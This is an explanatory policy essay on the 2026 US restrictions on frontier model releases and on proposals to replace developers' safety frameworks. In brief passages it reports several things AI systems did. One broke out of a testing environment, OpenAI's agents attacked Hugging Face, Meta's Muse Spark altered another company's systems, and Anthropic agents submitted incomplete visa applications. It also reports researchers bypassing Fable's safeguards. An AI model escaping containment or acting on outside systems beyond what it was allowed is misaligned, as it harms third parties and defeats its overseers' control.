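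Incidents probably explain more of the recent pressure. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors announced it, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. A duty to publish a framework also doesn't have to lead to stricter rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

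European law comes closest to requiring a license, since regulators can remove a model from the market, but developers don't need approval before selling one. The United States had no licensing statute when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

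## Why did the US government begin controlling model releases?

The Trump administration opposed AI regulation, but between April and July 2026 it limited who could use four of the most powerful American models. It used export-control law against two of them and relied on requests for the others.

| Model | What the government did | Legal basis | Dates | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Opposed giving it to about 70 more organisations | None made public | Late April; apparently over by 2 June | Unclear |
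| Claude Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign users, so Anthropic withdrew it worldwide | Export-control law | 12 to 30 June | A new filter and security commitments |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Export-control law | 12 to 30 June; partly relaxed on 26 June | The same |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit it to approved companies | None; a request | 26 June to 9 July | More government testing and meetings |

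### The refusal over Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April. It gave the model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because hackers might misuse its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The administration wanted wider access for itself, and on 17 April it described a meeting with Dario Amodei as "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

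Less than two weeks later, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand the programme to about 120 organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials were worried about security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), but it did not go ahead with the expansion.

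Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had any legal right to interfere, though he thought Anthropic was wise not to test this. He also cited Neil Chilson, who opposes government approval for models and warned that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections.

The White House had presumably dropped its objection by 2 June, when Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Robelk's *Fable 5 is gone from model lists* contains a copy of the announcement.

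### An order that disclaimed licensing

Meanwhile, officials were drafting an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the idea, but David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute campaign against the order, according to Fortune (2026). Lawfare reported that the White House cancelled the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

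He signed a revised order on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", whom the government may help to choose. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does.

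The government was therefore setting its own capability threshold, but developers could not look it up as they could OpenAI's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order also did not define a covered model and gave agencies until 1 August to settle the details.

Opponents of licensing could take some comfort from a clause stating that nothing in the section on model releases authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause did not forbid licensing under other laws, and a later clause preserved agencies' existing powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

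### How Fable 5 went off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to keep both models from foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in America.

A Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026) said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes testing his access with an automated script, which stopped working at 9:59 that evening.

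The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

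If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable took very little away from attackers. But the company ran this comparison itself and wanted its product back. Officials may also have worried that someone who could get past one safeguard would soon get past others.

### Is using a model an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a particular company that it now needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

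It was unclear whether either power applied. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The second power concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

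Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines another part of the theory. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights.

The rules exclude the machine-readable version of an ordinary program, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department could argue that a rival can still distil Fable from its answers, but it is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for Fable than for an ordinary program.

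A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### What Anthropic did to get its models back

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

To satisfy officials, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic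 agreed to a set of security commitments. Cooperation that the June order called voluntary had become one of the conditions for getting a model back.

The decision seems to have involved few of the usual checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Members of Congress had asked in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), who in the administration decided whether access could return, and by what criteria.

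### The request to OpenAI

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 government-approved companies. It had expected to release the model in stages but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

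The company had judged that GPT-5.6 was below its Critical cyber threshold, so its framework allowed a public release with suitable safeguards. The government restricted the model more than the framework did, which suggests that officials were not simply enforcing developers' own standards.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

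The official was right that OpenAI had no legal duty to ask. But the company had just seen the government force its main rival's best model off the market, so refusing the request would have been a considerable risk.

### Ball's case that this was licensing

When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball argued that the voluntary testing programme was really a compulsory licensing system. Later that month, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that the restrictions had proved him right. Ball, who says he was not speaking for OpenAI, thinks a developer now needs government consent in practice, regardless of the law.

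Anthropic had reason to think it could release Fable without asking for permission. Ball points out in another Hyperdimensional essay that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement and that its testing programme did not yet exist. Sacks had also called GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available.

Ball was most troubled that nobody, including the officials granting approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. An airline can read the safety rules before it buys an aeroplane, but Anthropic learned what would satisfy the government only by negotiating after it had lost its product. Ball also doubted that officials could write a good standard soon. They had dismissed CAISI's new director, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him.

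He predicted that officials without a standard would refuse every request. That was too pessimistic, since Fable and GPT-5.6 were both widely available within three weeks of being restricted. But each company won release by persuading officials about a particular model, so the next developer learned little about what it would have to do.

Ball argues that even short delays are expensive, because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months and a rival's release date stays the same, an 18-day ban removes about 15 per cent of it. Developers also need feedback from ordinary customers to find out which safeguards block too much harmless work.

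De facto licensing is a fair description of what happened to these models. It did not amount to a licensing system for the whole industry, because the publicly known restrictions covered only two companies and ended within weeks. But a developer planning its next release could not safely assume that the government would not intervene.

### Did developers' warnings frighten the government?

Ball says that Marc Andreessen and other industry figures blame the people who warned about AI for provoking the government. The Mythos case gives this explanation some support. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too risky for general release, and officials considered the executive order after the model's debut. Officials also adopted Anthropic's method of starting with trusted partners. If Sacks was right that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, the government tolerated the one released with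 less alarm.

The later restrictions fit this explanation less well. By June, Anthropic was assuring the public that Fable's safeguards made it safe to use, and the government changed its mind because of Amazon's report. OpenAI was also reassuring about GPT-5.6, saying it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, but officials restricted it anyway. Ball thinks officials were responding to what the models could do. Warnings may have alerted them to the danger earlier, but that would count against the warnings only if the danger was exaggerated.

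### Did resistance to modest rules leave no alternative?

Mowshowitz blames the opponents of regulation. He argues that they treated even preparatory rules as tyranny and insisted they would never be needed, so the government had to improvise when they were. Ball similarly blames people inside and outside the administration who had played down the risks for a year.

In April, before the restrictions, Leicht warned accelerationists in *Failing the Future* that stalling would lead politicians to rush into "idiosyncratic improvisations" when the pressure to act became too strong. He was right about the improvisation but wrong about the timing and the main cause, since he expected public anger to cause the crisis around 2028.

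This explains the confusion better than it explains the decision to intervene. It also assumes that modest rules would have supplied the missing process, but the disclosure and reporting rules that accelerationists had fought would not have specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before Lutnick could withdraw a model.

Testing alone would not have been enough. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but the government still withdrew Fable three days after the release. A better process would have needed clear criteria and someone with the legal authority to apply them. Anthropic wants the government to have that authority, but many accelerationists would call it licensing.

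### Was it about Anthropic?

The administration and Anthropic were already fighting. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February because it would not supply a model without limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ball adds that Anthropic supported Democratic candidates and that many people in Washington saw its release of Mythos as a move against the government.

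The government threatened Anthropic with prosecution on a Friday evening, while it sent OpenAI a request after a month of discussions. This difference may suggest a grudge against Anthropic. But OpenAI had previewed its model with officials, whereas Ball says that before the government imposed the controls, Anthropic had refused a demand to take Fable down. A government with no grudge might also treat a company that refused more harshly than one that cooperated.

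The restrictions on OpenAI make it unlikely that politics was the government's main reason for intervening. Politics better explains why the action against Fable was so severe. Staff changes may also have mattered. Mowshowitz cites a New York Times report that partly attributed the new policy to Sacks's departure, after which White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over much of his role.

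### What evidence would settle it?

Officials' internal messages from April to June would be the most useful evidence. If officials mostly discussed Anthropic's public statements, the company's warnings mattered more than Ball thinks. If they relied on the government's own tests, they would probably have acted even if Anthropic had said nothing.

To judge the role of politics, researchers would need to know how officials treated an equally serious jailbreak at another company. In their letter, members of Congress asked whether the department had sent similar orders to other developers. If other companies received only a phone call for the same weakness and were no more cooperative than Anthropic, the difference would be hard to explain on security grounds.

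Testing Mowshowitz's explanation requires comparing this case with one in which the government had prepared. If Congress passed a law with published criteria and officials still withdrew models without explanation, the lack of a process would look less important as a cause. Drafts of the Fable letter could also show whether officials looked for a narrower power without finding one.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

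The administration returned to voluntary promises on September 29, when Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI.

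On 17 October, Clayton said the force was considering requiring developers to report incidents (MeriTalk, 2026). He cited as an example a test in which Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. He said the government must be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks someone's site.

Clayton said he wanted the government to be informed at each step without holding developers back, and he did not propose a permit. But the companies had also kept the government informed about GPT-5.6, and officials used what they learned to limit its release. The effect of reporting will depend largely on whether the force also recommends limits on what officials may do with the reports. Its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027, about a month after the new Congress meets.

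## What would the critics put in place of the frameworks?

Clayton's task force will have several alternatives to consider from critics of the safety frameworks. Some would make developers pay for the harm their models cause, while others would punish only people who misuse the models, and these two ideas conflict more than their supporters usually admit.

### Making developers pay

Product liability lets people injured by a defective product claim damages from its maker. A developer that expects to pay for such harm has a reason to add precautions as long as each extra dollar spent on safety saves at least a dollar in likely claims. No official has to choose the precautions, and a harmless model can go on sale as soon as it is ready.

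David Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. In his September reply to Anthropic and OpenAI, he told them to stop pretending they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). A month earlier he had called the proposed standards body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would queue for tests in the same way while China pulled ahead.

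A deadline can prevent such a queue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a scheme in which the government must test a model before its release but can't block the release, and the developer may proceed if the testers miss the deadline. The drawback is that an understaffed testing office has little effect.

Sacks is right that approval can weaken liability. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device bars many claims under state law. But a year later it let a patient sue over the label of an approved drug. Congress could write an AI law that bars such claims or one that allows them.

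Liability works best when the company can afford the damage. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It would save money by not buying a $3 billion safeguard that removed the danger. It would also gain nothing by reducing the possible harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion, since either would bankrupt it.

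The firm also has to believe in the risk. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". If the firm's executives agreed and put the chance of disaster at one in 10,000, they would calculate an expected loss of only $10 million.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, discusses a partial remedy. The law would let people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, and courts would add punitive damages to the compensation. Suppose a firm risks a catastrophe too large for it to pay for, and also has a 10 per cent chance of a smaller, similar accident that would do $1 billion in damage. Adding $90 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident would raise the firm's expected loss by $9 billion, enough to cover $9 billion of expected harm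 from the catastrophe.

To reach that figure, though, the court would have to estimate how likely the trillion-dollar disaster had been, which is the kind of guess that critics of the frameworks object to. The remedy also depends on companies expecting a smaller accident before the large one.

Claimants also have to prove that the model caused the harm. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If a terrorist used a chatbot, a textbook and advice from a friend with a biology degree, a court would struggle to decide which of them had made the attack possible.

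*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that European law will make some claims easier from 9 December 2026, when it starts treating standalone software as a product under strict liability. Claimants won't have to prove that the maker was careless, and in some technically complex cases courts can presume that a defect caused the damage. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks wants America to make, but the European Union has these rules in addition to its AI Act, while Sacks wants liability to replace an approval process.

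Developers of open-weight models are the hardest to sue. Someone who posts a model with its refusals removed may be anonymous, and a foreign company may own nothing that an American court could seize. The new European rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Liability would therefore mostly affect large closed developers, most of which already have safety frameworks.

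### Punishing the user instead

Jeremy Howard would regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. He argues that toolmakers shouldn't be held responsible when someone uses a general-purpose tool to do harm. He would therefore excuse developers in many of the cases where Sacks expects liability to keep them careful.

Howard reasons that a model only turns one set of numbers into another, so it can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. But he wants companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and he would require safety checks and audits in advance for some of these connections.

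Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) takes a similar approach in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, and its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, defends it in Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. The firm wants to make clear that existing criminal, civil rights and consumer protection laws apply when people use AI. It also wants the Justice Department to look for gaps in those laws, and it wants agencies to have the money and technical experts to enforce them.

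Relying on the law to deal with misuse of AI is a good plan for fraud or discrimination in hiring, because the police can arrest a fraudster and an employer can compensate the people it wrongly rejected. But it is a poor plan for users the law can't punish or deter. By a16z's own account, AI will strengthen hostile states, international cybercrime groups and lone attackers. An American court can rarely try a foreign intelligence officer, and prison doesn't deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

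On cyber attacks, a16z answers that "AI does not create net-new incremental risk", because it helps defenders as well as attackers. But the two sides may not benefit equally. The firm describes what sounds very much like a new risk when it says, in the same passage, that AI lets people with minimal technical skills carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure that only the most capable states and criminal groups attempt today.

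Development and use have also become harder to separate since Howard wrote in 2023. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, with no customer involved. Howard could reasonably count the test as use and hold OpenAI responsible. But a law covering such tests would regulate part of how companies develop models, which he wanted to avoid.

### Building better defences

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more faith in making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks (resilience) than in trying to limit who can get powerful AI (nonproliferation). They expect such limits to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they worry that a society that relies on a few guarded models will be badly prepared if one leaks.

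Breakthrough Journal similarly expects the necessary measures to be more readily available and less sweeping than either side of the AI safety debate believes. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers studying environmental warnings, think new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, offered accelerationists an approach he called "d/acc" in his November 2023 essay "My Techno-Optimism". The "d" stands mainly for defence. He shares much of Marc Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks the order in which inventions arrive matters. He would speed up the ones that protect people, such as more secure software, cleaner indoor air and faster detection of outbreaks. Screening orders for synthetic DNA fits the same idea.

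The main difficulty is getting people to pay for defence. In *New Policy Memo*, Dario Marino of the Manhattan Institute cites an economics paper that found the firms most at risk of cyber attack systematically underinvest in defence. One likely reason is that a company with weak security bears only part of the damage, while its customers bear the rest. In January 2025 Buterin suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give a hospital or power company more reason to fix its software, though it would also punish the victim of an attack.

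Defences also take time to build, and a developer can provide some of that time by holding back a dangerous model.

Buterin did not think defence would always be enough either. He wrote in 2025 that if liability proved too weak, he would favour a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's contains anything nearly as drastic.

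### Releasing open models on a schedule

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed a trade between AI companies and the government. The companies would get the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

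Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, who wrote the proposal, want American models to replace Chinese ones as the usual choice for people who run their own AI. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face, and American ones 36.5 per cent. They blame this partly on American companies' irregular releases, which give a start-up no assurance that a better version will follow. Any company with servers can host an open model, so competition between hosts pushes the price of using it towards the cost of computing.

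Their plan would still apply a capability threshold, because an evaluator would have to establish what a model can do and decide how much danger is too much before a company publishes the weights. The main difference from today's frameworks is that someone outside the company would make that judgement. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, made a similar proposal in 2024, recommending that the government set criteria for which models need testing before anyone makes their weights widely available.

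A recent incident at Meta shows why open models need such tests too. During cybersecurity testing, an outside tester's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that Meta's plan to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, is no reason to test that version less rigorously.

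A fixed schedule would put pressure on the evaluators. If a model failed just before its release date, the company would have to miss the date or persuade the evaluators to relent. A mistake would be permanent, because nobody can recall published weights. Gupta, Fuller and Speer concede that only a narrow range of models would beat Chinese ones, be safe to publish and pose no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

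The trade also works only if companies value what they get. Just Security reports that antitrust law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms about security, so the protection would have some value, but the companies might not think it enough to justify publishing models that compete with the ones they sell. Congress might not offer the protection, since some lawmakers share the FTC chairman's doubts about a waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

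### One national rule

Andreessen Horowitz does accept some federal regulation. It wants Congress to govern how companies develop models, with states free to police harmful uses and hear injury claims. It also accepts a duty of disclosure, which it compares to the nutrition labels on food. Developers of the more powerful base models would state:

- who built the model
- when they released it and what period its training data covers
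- what it is for, and what kinds of input and output it handles
- which languages it supports
- its licence or terms of service

A customer could learn from this list that a model handles Portuguese, but not whether it had helped novices plan a biological attack. a16z suggests that a federal office could test models for such dangers, including the ability to evade human control. It doesn't say what should happen if a model proves dangerous.

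Dean Ball also opposes licensing but would require much more. His plan in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* leaves compensation to the courts and bars states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. But developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Ball would put something close to today's safety frameworks into federal law and let each company decide what its own framework promised.

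The White House's four-page proposal of March 2026 was closer to a16z's. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, defends its limits on state laws that would hold developers responsible for harm done by other people, and points out that it would leave general injury law in place. Mowshowitz, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, objects that it would override California's and New York's frontier AI laws and replace them with almost nothing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping limits on state laws.

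Proposals to override state AI laws have also met resistance in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast.

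### Which proposals leave room for a framework?

All of these proposals would let a company keep its own safety framework. They differ mainly on laws that require one and on government approval of new models.

| Proposal | Company's own framework | Law requiring a framework | Government approval of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Useful as evidence of care | Can work alongside, as in Europe | Sacks wants liability instead |
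| Regulation of uses | Optional | Replaced | Replaced, except for checks on some sensitive uses |
| Resilience and d/acc | Can give defenders time | Can work alongside | Meant to make it less necessary |
| Scheduled open releases | Can work alongside | Can work alongside | Independent evaluators would clear each scheduled open release |
| a16z's national rule | Optional | State laws give way to a list of basic facts | Not proposed |
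| Ball's national rule | Companies must disclose their approach | Becomes federal | Not proposed |

Liability and frameworks would strengthen each other. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms as the backstop for a developer's other duties. In negligence cases, a16z wants judges to consider whether a company took good-faith precautions in line with the best practice for its industry and size. A published framework would help a judge decide what that practice is, and a developer that had broken its own framework would have to explain why.

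Abandoning their frameworks all at once wouldn't protect developers from liability. In 1932 an American court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies didn't supply them. A court could likewise find the whole AI industry careless. Without any frameworks to consult, it would have to work out what a careful developer does.
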